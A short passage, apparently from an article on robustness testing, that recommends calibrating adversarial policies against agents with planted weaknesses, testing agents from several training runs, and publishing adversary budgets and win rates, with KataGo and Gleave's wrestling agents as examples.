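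Before taking a failed attack as evidence that an agent is robust, the designer can test the adversary on an agent with a deliberately planted weakness. If the adversary can't find that weakness, its failure against the real agent is only weak evidence. An adversary limited to 1% of the victim's training compute would have found KataGo's passing error but probably not the ring attack, so allowing 10% or more seems reasonable when a failure by the agent would be serious.

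Testing agents from several training runs makes a designer more likely to find a weakness. The wrestlers in Gleave's experiments were trained by the same method with different random seeds, yet adversaries' success rates against them ranged from 45% to 88%. If a third of runs produce an easily beaten agent, a designer who trains only one agent has a 67% chance of missing the problem, which falls to 13% with five. Each agent needs its own adversary, because an adversary that beats one agent may fail against another.

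The release record should include the adversaries' access, computing budget and search settings, along with their best win rate and the number of games played. Others can then check a claim such as "Five adversaries, each with 10% of the agent's training budget, won no more than 4% of 1,000 games", or try to overturn it with a larger budget or a different method.
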